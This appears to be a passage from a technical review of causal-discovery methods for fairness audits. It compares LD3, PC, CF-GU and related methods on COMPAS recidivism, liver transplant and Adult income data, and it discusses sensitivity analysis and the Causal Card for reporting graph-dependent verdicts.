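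The final test also has a flaw that more data cannot fix. Suppose the firm ignores sex, but both sex and vacancies influence which department people apply to. Department is then a collider between sex and vacancies, so among applicants to the same department, sex is associated with vacancies and hence with the offer. Because the final test holds department fixed but not vacancies, it shows a direct effect that does not exist. The published proof of the method does not account for this case. An auditor can avoid the error by also holding vacancies fixed, as the calculation of the weighted effect already does.

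### The two assumptions about the outcome

Like PC, LD3 assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and a graph without loops. It adds two assumptions about the outcome.

**The outcome has no effects among the recorded variables.** An auditor can usually ensure this by removing every variable that describes events after the decision. For instance, Maasch and colleagues left out later reoffending when the outcome was the COMPAS score, although ProPublica's regression had controlled for it.

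This method assumes that the records include every direct cause of the outcome. Hidden variables elsewhere in the graph do no harm, so this is weaker than PC's assumption that the records include every common cause. Even this weaker assumption is hard to meet, because an employer or a court rarely records everything it considered.

Maasch and colleagues tested the second assumption by hiding one variable at a time in simulated data from an 18-variable graph with a true direct effect of 1.25. The estimate stayed at about 1.25 when the hidden variable was not a direct cause of the outcome. Hiding either of two direct causes raised it to about 1.7, but hiding other direct causes barely changed it. In one case, LD3 adjusted for a cause of the hidden variable instead, which worked just as well.

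The structural criterion was correct in all of these runs, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable. Every run had a direct effect, so the correct answer was always 1, and a hidden cause tends to push the answer towards 1. The runs did not include the dangerous case for an audit, where there is a hidden cause but no direct effect.

### Race, COMPAS scores and reoffending

Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to the COMPAS records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. They asked whether race directly affects the tool's general recidivism score (1 to 10) and, separately, whether it directly affects actual reoffending within two years. The seven other variables were sex, age group, prior convictions, charge degree and three variables counting juvenile offences.

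They compared LD3 with PC and with LDECC, another local method, which learns the edges around a single variable. They ran each method at three significance levels, then estimated the weighted effect with double machine learning, which predicts both race and the outcome from the adjustment set and measures how the unpredicted parts relate.

| Method | Significance level | Effect on score (points) | Arrow from race to reoffending | Effect on reoffending | p-value for reoffending |
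|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 0.005 | 0.694 | No | 0.003 | 0.87 |
| LD3 | 0.01 | 0.695 | Yes | 0.007 | 0.68 |
| LD3 | 0.05 | 0.657 | Yes | 0.005 | 0.77 |
| PC | 0.005 | 0.709 | Yes | 0.058 | 0.000 |
| PC | 0.01 | 0.710 | Yes | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| PC | 0.05 | 0.710 | Yes | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| LDECC | 0.005 | 0.711 | No | 0.012 | 0.45 |
| LDECC | 0.01 | 0.709 | Yes | 0.006 | 0.69 |
| LDECC | 0.05 | 1.559 | Yes | 0.082 | 0.000 |

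All three methods found an arrow from race to the score at every level, and every estimate of that effect had a p-value that rounded to 0.000. The average score was 5.37 for Black defendants and 3.74 for white defendants, a gap of 1.63 points. LD3's estimates are about two fifths of that gap. LDECC's estimate of 1.559 is almost the whole gap because at that level it found only one other direct cause, the degree of the charge, so it did not adjust for age or prior convictions.

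Missing causes also explain why the estimates for reoffending vary so much. At the two lower significance levels, PC adjusted only for prior convictions. Black defendants were on average five years younger than white defendants, and younger people reoffend more, so part of the effect of age appeared as a direct effect of race. At the 0.05 level, PC also found age and sex, and the estimated effect fell from 0.059 to 0.004. LDECC's estimate of 0.082 comes from a run that missed prior convictions. LD3 always included prior convictions, age, sex and the degree of the charge, and its estimate stayed near zero.

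In the earlier worked example, a lower significance level made the audit more lenient because it removed the edge between race and the label. Here it made PC's verdict harsher because it removed the edge between age and reoffending. An auditor therefore cannot assume that lowering the significance level always shifts the verdict in the same direction.

LD3 was less stable than its p-values suggest. Its structural criterion for reoffending was 0 at the lowest level and 1 at the other two. Someone who counted any direct arrow as unfair would therefore have reached a different verdict at the lowest level than at the other two, much as Binkytė and colleagues' verdicts on COMPAS changed with the method.

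An arrow with an average effect near zero could be a false alarm, or it could reflect opposite effects that cancel, as at the hypothetical firm described earlier, which disfavoured younger women and older men. The final test in LD3 can detect this pattern because it compares men and women within each age group. The weighted effect can miss it, so Maasch and colleagues advise caution with zero values. An auditor who finds an arrow but no average effect should report the effect separately for each subgroup.

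### Does COMPAS use race as an input?

If COMPAS does not take race as an input, the arrow from race to the score cannot mean that the tool directly uses a defendant's race. Public statements by the developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), suggest that race is not an input, though none of those cited here lists every input. *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* refers to the many "paths to crime" in the theories behind the tool and adds, "Race is not one of those paths." *Official Response to Science Advances* gives the number of inputs to the risk assessment as six and rejects a published figure of 137.

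The ProPublica file that LD3 used is missing several known influences on the score. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), the general recidivism score draws mainly on criminal history, juvenile delinquency, criminal associates and drug involvement. The file has counts for the first two but nothing on associates or drugs. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) says that an assessment combines official records with the defendant's own answers, but the file omits those answers too.

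This breaks LD3's second assumption. If police make more arrests in Black neighbourhoods, for example, Black defendants will know more people with criminal records, and a question about associates will raise their scores. If the data leave out the answers to that question, the effect appears as a direct arrow from race to the score. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved variables could explain some of the effect and that ProPublica's data alone cannot settle the matter.

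Coarse measurement could add to it, because LD3 used age groups instead of exact ages, and Black defendants may be younger than white defendants within the same group. As with working hours in the Adult example, a method can then find a direct edge even though the true path runs through a recorded variable.

LD3, PC and LDECC all used the same incomplete file, so their agreement does not make the result more reliable. Race most likely affects the score through inputs missing from the file, such as criminal associates. If so, the legal question would change from disparate treatment to disparate impact, and the auditor would have to judge whether criminal associates are a legitimate basis for the score or a proxy for race.

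The documentation also describes a possible direct route from sex to the score. Northpointe converts each raw score into a rank from 1 to 10 within one of the eight reference groups it offers, four male and four female, so a man and a woman with the same raw score can receive different ranks. LD3 listed sex as a direct cause of the score only at the 0.05 level.

For an algorithm, the list of inputs is a much better test than any discovery method, because it shows directly whether the tool uses race. LD3 is more useful when a person makes the decision or the developer refuses to disclose the inputs. But in those cases it is harder to know whether the records include every direct cause.

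### Sex and liver transplants

The second analysis asked whether a patient's sex directly affects the chance of receiving a donor liver in the United States. Maasch and colleagues used national records of 21,101 adult patients from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022, with 16 other variables. The effects in the table are differences between the sexes in percentage points, and the ranges cover significance levels of 0.01 and 0.05.

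| Method | Effect, 2017–2019 | Effect, 2020–2022 | Independence tests | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 3.2 | 71 to 75 | About 0.1 |
| LDECC | 4.8 to 4.9 | 3.2 | 3,188 to 69,926 | 20 to 520 |
| PC | 4.6 to 4.9 | 2.8 to 3.7 | 35,943 to 72,517 | 232 to 528 |

Every method found a direct arrow from sex to receiving a liver, and every effect was statistically significant. The methods differed in which other direct causes they found. LD3 always included the patient's age, region, exception status and initial MELD score (a measure of liver disease severity), which are known criteria in the allocation policy. For 2017–2019, PC found only sex, education and blood type at one significance level and only sex at the other, so its estimates are close to the unadjusted gap of 4.9 points.

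PC also returned arrows from weight to sex, height to sex, blood type to age and education to height. In LDECC's graph, the transplant decision affected variables that hospitals had recorded before it. These errors are good reason to trust both graphs less, but the comparison favours LD3. LD3 cannot draw an arrow from weight to sex because it draws only arrows into the outcome, and it assumes from the start that the outcome comes last. Time tiers would have prevented several of PC's and LDECC's mistakes.

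The direct effect of sex is open to the same doubt as the COMPAS result, because the records contain each patient's condition when they joined the waiting list but not how it changed afterwards. Height is another concern, because women in the 2017–2019 data were on average 14 centimetres shorter than men, and earlier research had linked differences in body size to women's poorer access to transplants.

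LD3 dropped height in every run, although it kept weight. One possible reason is that the variables also included body mass index, which hospitals calculate from height and weight. Once LD3 holds weight and body mass index fixed, height hardly varies, so the test in round 2 cannot detect its influence. Part of the apparent direct effect of sex may therefore run through height. An auditor should remove variables calculated from other variables before running LD3.

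The difference in speed matters little for a single run, since an auditor can wait nine minutes for PC. It matters more for checking whether the results are stable, which takes many runs. On 1,000 resampled versions of the liver data, LD3 would take under two minutes and PC about three to six days on the same computer.

### When the audit needs more than the direct effect

LD3 cannot distinguish confounders from mediators. In round 2 it keeps both because they remain related to the outcome, and it never tests which way the arrow between them and the attribute points. An auditor therefore cannot use its output to calculate the total, indirect or spurious effect. LD3 listed education, ethnicity and, in the later period, payment method among the direct causes of receiving a liver. Maasch and colleagues suggest investigating these further, but LD3 does not estimate how much any of them contributes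 to the gap between men and women.

An earlier method from some of the same researchers, *Local Discovery by Partitioning* (Maasch and colleagues, 2024), looks for the variables an auditor must adjust for to estimate the total effect. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of variables. The method must also find a variable that affects the outcome only through the protected attribute, according to *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* (2025). Nothing in an ordinary dataset affects a person's sex, so an audit of sex discrimination has no such variable. For political belief, the auditor would need something like a local campaign that changed people's views but had no other connection with hiring.

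The method can fail even when a suitable variable exists. *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* gives an example in which the true effect is zero and adjusting for one variable is enough to show it, but the method returns a warning that it cannot identify a valid adjustment set.

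## Auditing with several graphs or an incomplete one

When the data fit more than one graph, an auditor can calculate the effect under every graph she considers plausible and report how far the answers differ. The result depends on how she collects the graphs.

The simplest way to get several graphs is to run one method once and list every DAG in the equivalence class it returns, which is how Binkytė and colleagues obtained their ranges. In the invented audit of race, age and a risk label, two DAGs fit the 1,000 records equally well when the label must come last in the causal order. They give total effects of 0.21 and 0.05. The range between them is not a confidence interval, because the records don't make either end more likely than the other. Listing the DAGs this way also assumes that the method found the right edges. If PC misses the weak edge between race and the label, the class contains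 two different DAGs, with total effects of 0.168 and zero, and the direct effect is zero in both.

Bootstrapping reruns the discovery method on resampled records, which shows how easily the method could have missed an edge. In the invented audit, PC keeps the weak edge between race and the label in only about 28 percent of samples at the 0.05 significance level. That figure measures how reliably the test detects a relation of this size, not the probability that race directly affects the label. Every run also relies on the same assumptions, so if an unrecorded common cause creates a false edge in a large dataset, the method will find that edge in nearly every sample.

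Comparing methods can expose their assumptions. For example, PC and FCI may disagree about an edge because PC assumes there are no hidden common causes, while FCI allows for them. GES and BOSS make the same assumption as PC, so all three can agree on an edge and be wrong. The share of methods that agree on an edge is also not the probability that the edge exists, since an auditor could raise that share by adding another method similar to PC.

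### CF-GU: from resampled graphs to switched decisions

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) presents CF-GU, a procedure that combines bootstrapping with listing DAGs to check whether a trained classifier is counterfactually fair.

1. The auditor states what she knows, such as which variables come first and which arrows are impossible.
2. She draws bootstrap samples of the training records and runs BOSS on each, within those constraints.
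3. She lists every DAG in each resulting equivalence class and pools them.
4. She measures how much the pooled DAGs disagree. An arrow that appears in a share p of them has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 if all the DAGs agree and 1 if half of them contain the arrow. The entropy of the graph is the average over all arrows that appear at least once.
5. She fits equations to each DAG. For every person in a separate test set, she changes the protected attribute, recalculates the features it affects and runs the classifier on the result.
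6. For each DAG, she calculates the share of negative predictions that switch to positive and the share of positive ones that switch to negative. She reports the average of each rate and an interval that covers 95 percent of the DAGs.

Valério and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with a protected attribute A and two features, X1 and X2. They trained a logistic regression on the features alone. Without constraints, changing A from 0 to 1 switched an average of 20.5 percent of negative predictions to positive, with an interval from 0 to 60 percent. When they required A to come first, the average rose to 57.9 percent and the interval narrowed to between 50.0 and 66.7 percent.

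Almost none of the graphs has a rate near the average of 20.5 percent. BOSS returned only two equivalence classes in 100 samples. The published total of 327 DAGs is possible only if 91 samples gave the line A – X1 – X2, which has three DAGs, and nine gave a triangle, which has six. A comes first in 109 of these DAGs, which have rates near 58 percent. In 200 others, A affects neither feature, so no decision switches. The average therefore depends mostly on how many DAGs of each kind an equivalence class contains. An auditor should look at the separate rates before quoting their mean.

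### COMPAS and Adult under CF-GU

In the COMPAS analysis, the outcome is a classifier's prediction that a defendant will reoffend within two years. Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers, without race as a feature, on 4,920 Black and white defendants and tested them on another 1,230. They put race, age and sex before all other variables and ruled out arrows among those three. The table gives the shares of predictions that switched, with intervals from 100 bootstrap samples.

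| Classifier | White changed to Black: "won't reoffend" becomes "will" | Black changed to white: "will reoffend" becomes "won't" |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.422 (0.417 to 0.423) | 0.372 (0.367 to 0.373) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.288 (0.288 to 0.288) | 0.282 (0.282 to 0.282) |
| Logistic regression | 0.265 (0.245 to 0.291) | 0.391 (0.374 to 0.417) |

With constraints, the entropy of the whole graph fell from 0.59 to 0.26, but the entropy of the part that starts at race rose from 0.26 to 0.33. The switch rates still became more certain. One likely reason is that the graphs disagreed mainly about arrows among the mediators, which matter little for a total effect.

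On Adult, the classifiers predict high income without using sex. The first run had no constraints and pointed to no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. Valério and colleagues then placed age, native country, race and sex before every other variable, again with no arrows among those four. With these constraints, the verdict changed to unfairness against women, with high confidence.

Both runs used the same records. Since the classifiers do not use sex as an input, changing a person's sex can alter a prediction only through features that sex affects. If BOSS draws an arrow into sex, from marital status for example, that route disappears. The time order forbids such arrows, so any edge between sex and a later variable counts as an effect of sex. The second verdict is more credible because a person's marital status does not determine their sex, but much of the confidence in it comes from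 the constraint. It also covers every route from sex to the prediction, so an auditor who accepts education as an explaining variable would still need a path-specific analysis.

Valério and colleagues suggest that the data support a constraint if it lowers the uncertainty and don't support it if it raises the uncertainty. Their Adult results count against this rule, because the time-order constraint raised the entropy from 0.50 to 0.67 even though it excluded only unrealistic graphs. A bad constraint can also lower the entropy. For example, if the auditor forbade every arrow, all her graphs would be identical.

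### A narrow interval can miss the right answer

Suppose the auditor of the invented risk tool decides that race comes before age at arrest. Age is then a mediator in every bootstrap graph that links the two. The estimated total effect is the raw gap of 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.15 to 0.27. If age is in fact a confounder, the correct total effect is 0.05. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.204 and 0.216 and still exclude 0.05.

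The intervals from CF-GU have the same limitation, because BOSS assumes that the records include every common cause and have no selection bias. The second assumption is doubtful for COMPAS, whose records cover only people who were arrested.

The equations add another assumption. Valério and colleagues fitted linear equations, so changing a defendant's race from white to Black shifts the number of prior convictions by the same amount whether the person has none or twenty. Changing it from Black to white can push the number below zero. Different equations could produce different switch rates from the same graphs. An interval such as 0.288 to 0.288 therefore covers only the graphs that one method returned under one set of constraints, and an auditor should label it that way.

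### Working with a graph that stays incomplete

Other methods draw conclusions from a CPDAG without choosing among its DAGs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the variables into definite descendants of the protected attribute, definite non-descendants, and possible descendants, which descend from it in only some DAGs of the class. A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever DAG in the class is true.

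A variable can be a definite descendant of the attribute even when every edge at the attribute is undirected. Suppose political belief has undirected edges to address and to community service, and each of those has an arrow to a hiring score. Address and service have no edge between them. If both caused belief, belief would be a collider, and the CPDAG would show the arrows. So belief must cause at least one of them, and through it the score. An auditor could report that belief affects the score without knowing whether the effect runs through address, service or both.

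Zuo and colleagues also prove that no possible descendants remain if nothing causes the protected attribute. Every edge at the attribute then points away from it. The next edge along a path must also point away from the attribute, because the opposite direction would create a collider that the method did not find. The auditor can then select fair features as if she knew the true DAG.

This guarantee assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias. The assumption matters for COMPAS because race and age are correlated in that data. If nothing causes race and nothing unrecorded links it to age, the edge between them can only be race → age, and a fair predictor may not use age. Valério and colleagues also assume that nothing causes race, but they forbid this edge, so they treat age as unaffected by race. Two auditors who agree that nothing causes race could therefore disagree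 about whether a classifier may use age.

Zuo and colleagues also measured how much this caution reduces accuracy. In simulations with 10 variables, the average prediction error was 0.62 with all features and 1.14 with only definite non-descendants. Adding the possible descendants lowered the error to 1.03, with an average unfairness of 0.023, compared with 0.288 with all features. They derived each CPDAG from the true graph, so these results include no discovery errors.

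Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, tested the strict version with graphs that PC learned from simulated data. Average unfairness was between 0.052 and 0.073, on a scale where the true graph would have given zero. The guarantee holds for the class that contains the true DAG, and PC did not always find that class.

Su and colleagues' own method keeps all the features and calculates how unfair a prediction could be. For example, an auditor might ask how a classifier would have treated non-white defendants with three prior convictions had they been white. If race may affect convictions, these defendants might not have had three, and a CPDAG may not determine a single answer. Su and colleagues prove that there is a single answer if none of the variables that define the group could be descendants of the protected attribute. Otherwise, their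 method goes through every combination of possible descendants and returns the lowest and highest results. It needs only the edges around the attribute and some extra independence tests.

In a simulation with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true effect for all four groups, but three of the four ranges also included zero. For one group, the true effect was 0.146 and the bounds were −0.102 and 0.197, so an auditor could not have told from the bounds whether the classifier disadvantaged that group.

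### Graphs over groups of variables

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of edges the discovery method must decide. The analyst groups the variables, for example by putting all medical test results together, and the method learns only the arrows between groups. The fairness criterion, interventional fairness, requires predictions to have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives the protected attribute, while a second intervention holds any explaining variables fixed. Because this criterion applies to populations rather than individuals, it avoids the problem of people who would have had different convictions.

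A graph over groups usually leaves several adjustment sets possible. Chikahara's algorithm lists candidates so that at least one is valid for the true graph. If the graph leaves too much undetermined to do this, the algorithm splits some groups and learns the graph again. Training then tries to reduce the largest disparity that any of the sets gives. In the race and age example, the possible sets are no variables and age alone, with disparities of 0.21 and 0.05, so training would try to reduce the 0.21. Using the largest disparity suits a developer who wants to be cautious, but someone accusing the developer should be able to show that even the smallest disparity is too large.

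Chikahara's method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the groups have no independences beyond those their graph implies, and that the arrows between groups form no loop. A group containing both age and prior convictions would break the last assumption if age came before race, because the group would then come both before and after race. In simulations with linear relations and 45 variables in 15 groups, the method's average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 and 0.052 for two methods that learned the graph variable by variable. The results varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for Chikahara's method.

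The next table compares a predictor that uses all features with the fair version in each study. Each study measured unfairness on its own scale, so figures are comparable only within a row. AUC measures how well a predictor ranks people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Dataset | Prediction quality | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 395 students' grades | Error 3.49 → 3.51 | 0.761 → 0 |
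| Su and colleagues | Adult | Accuracy 78.7% → 75.3% | 0.193 → 0.043 |
| Su and colleagues | COMPAS | Accuracy 68.3% → 65.2% | 0.232 → 0.048 |
| Chikahara | Adult | AUC 0.874 → 0.829 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| Chikahara | German credit | AUC 0.762 → 0.760 | 0.173 → 0.065 |

None of these promising results tests whether the graphs were right. The zero in the first row follows from the method, since the predictor uses only features that the learned graph places outside the influence of sex. Su and colleagues drew a DAG at random from PC's output and treated it as the truth. Chikahara measured unfairness with graphs from earlier studies. If those graphs are wrong, the real unfairness could be larger or smaller than measured.

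### Sensitivity analysis for hidden causes

All these methods for incomplete graphs assume that the records include every common cause. Sensitivity analysis relaxes that assumption while keeping the graph's other arrows. Kareem and Çeliktaş did this by adding a confounder of increasing strength to their simulated credit data.

In the invented audit, non-white defendants are 5 percentage points more likely to get the high-risk label than white defendants of the same age. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as living in a certain neighbourhood, raises the chance of the label by 20 points. It would explain the whole difference if it were 25 points more common among non-white defendants at each age, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. A factor that raised the chance by 10 points would have to be 50 points more common. An auditor can't tell from the records whether such a factor exists, but someone who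 knows the county may be able to judge whether one that strong is plausible.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball et al., 2019) applies this idea to counterfactual fairness. Its example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and an admission test. Race influences both, and earlier grades influence the test score. One way to build a fair predictor is to use only what remains of the earlier grades and the test score after subtracting what the causes of each predict. But this works only if the two remainders are independent. If something unrecorded affects both grades and test scores, the calculated remainders may still contain information about race.

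Kilbertus and colleagues build the predictor as if the two remainders were independent. They then suppose that the remainders correlate, recalculate each student's counterfactual grades and scores, and measure how much the predictions change. An auditor can set a maximum correlation and report the worst result within it, or find the smallest correlation that would produce an unacceptable result. In Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments, fairness deteriorated less for the counterfactually fair predictor, even under strong confounding, than for predictors that used all features or all except the protected attribute.

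Varying the graph gives separate estimates of the total effect, such as 0.21 and 0.05, while varying a hidden cause gives a continuous range around each. If hidden causes could move the estimate by up to 0.03 either way, the total effect would lie between 0.18 and 0.24 under the mediator graph and between 0.02 and 0.08 under the confounder graph. An auditor who ran the sensitivity analysis only on the mediator graph would miss the lower range.

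*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2024) offers a neural-network sensitivity framework for causal fairness. *Causal Humility* cites it and *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that fairness conclusions depend on assumptions about unobserved confounding. That description doesn't quite fit *The Fragility of Fairness*, which is about flawed data rather than hidden confounding of a causal effect.

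Fawkes and colleagues examine ordinary fairness metrics, which compare groups without separating causal routes, and three ways in which the data behind them can mislead:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real one. A firm that wants good employees may train its model on performance reviews that are themselves biased.
- The outcome may be missing for some people. A bank knows who repaid only among those it lent to.
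- The decision-maker's other policies may affect the outcome. If the bank charges one group higher interest, more of that group will default.

One study represents each of three data problems as a causal graph, sets how severe the problem may be, and calculates the lowest and highest values the fairness metric could then take. All 14 benchmark datasets it examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60 percent had all three. Realistic amounts of bias could make the bounds too wide to be useful. Demographic parity, which compares only the shares of positive predictions across groups, was the most robust metric. Metrics that measure how often a positive prediction is correct were the most fragile.

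None of the graph-based ranges in this section accounts for a mislabelled outcome, so an auditor who has settled on a graph should still check what the outcome column records.

### Reporting a verdict that depends on the graph

*Causal Humility* is mainly about how findings lose their caveats between the analyst and the people who act on them. It proposes that the authority of a causal claim should match the evidence for it. It requires analysts to disclose the assumptions that matter, leave the claim open to challenge, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and keep the institution's action in proportion to the evidence and the stakes.

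The Causal Card is a six-field form for meeting these requirements. The right-hand column of the table shows the entries for the invented audit.

| Field | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context and claim | The setting, outcome, population and exact claim | Race has a total effect of more than 0.10 on the high-risk label |
| Causal representation | The graphs considered and where they came from | Two DAGs from one equivalence class, with the label last |
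| Assumptions and omissions | What the claim depends on and what the data lack | No hidden cause links race and the label; no data on neighbourhood or poverty |
| Stability and contestability | Whether the finding survives other plausible choices | 0.21 if race affects age at arrest, 0.05 if age is a confounder |
| Epistemic status | Stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved | Assumption-sensitive |
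| Governance response | The action taken or recommended | No finding yet; compare defendants' ages with those of the county's residents |

The status applies to a single claim, not to the whole graph. In the same audit, the claim that race has a direct effect of 0.05 holds under both graphs, so it could count as stable. But its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.12, and none of the six fields covers sampling error. An auditor should add the interval, or readers may take "stable" to mean "established".

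The boundary between "assumption-sensitive" and "unresolved" is also vague. *Causal Humility* deliberately sets no numerical thresholds, and its sample card for Adult, which compares the PC, GES and FCI graphs, gives the status as "Assumption-sensitive / unresolved". An auditor could call a claim assumption-sensitive if they can name the assumption that changes it, and unresolved if the available graphs do not determine an answer at all.

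The last field keeps the decision separate from the analysis. An institution may act on an unresolved claim if the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse, for example by restricting a tool while it collects more data. Acting doesn't make the claim more certain. *Causal Humility* also warns against declaring a system fair because an audit found no unfairness under one graph.

It is harder to decide which alternative graphs to include on the card. A company that wants to delay a remedy could make almost any finding assumption-sensitive by adding enough far-fetched graphs. An accuser could make the same finding look stable by leaving out graphs that would change it. *Causal Humility* recognises that institutions may exaggerate or understate uncertainty to suit themselves. It says that evidence and subject knowledge should limit the set of graphs, but it offers no general rule.

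For disputes that dates cannot settle, such as whether race affects age at arrest, the auditor could ask both sides to propose graphs before anyone calculates an effect, and record why she rejects any of them. This would make it harder to choose graphs by their results, though someone would still have to decide which reasons are good enough.

Nobody has yet tested the cards with auditors. *Causal Humility* leaves open whether analysts would fill in the fields consistently, and whether managers who read "assumption-sensitive" would decide differently. A simple trial could give two groups of reviewers the same audit, with a card for one group and an ordinary summary for the other, and compare their written conclusions.
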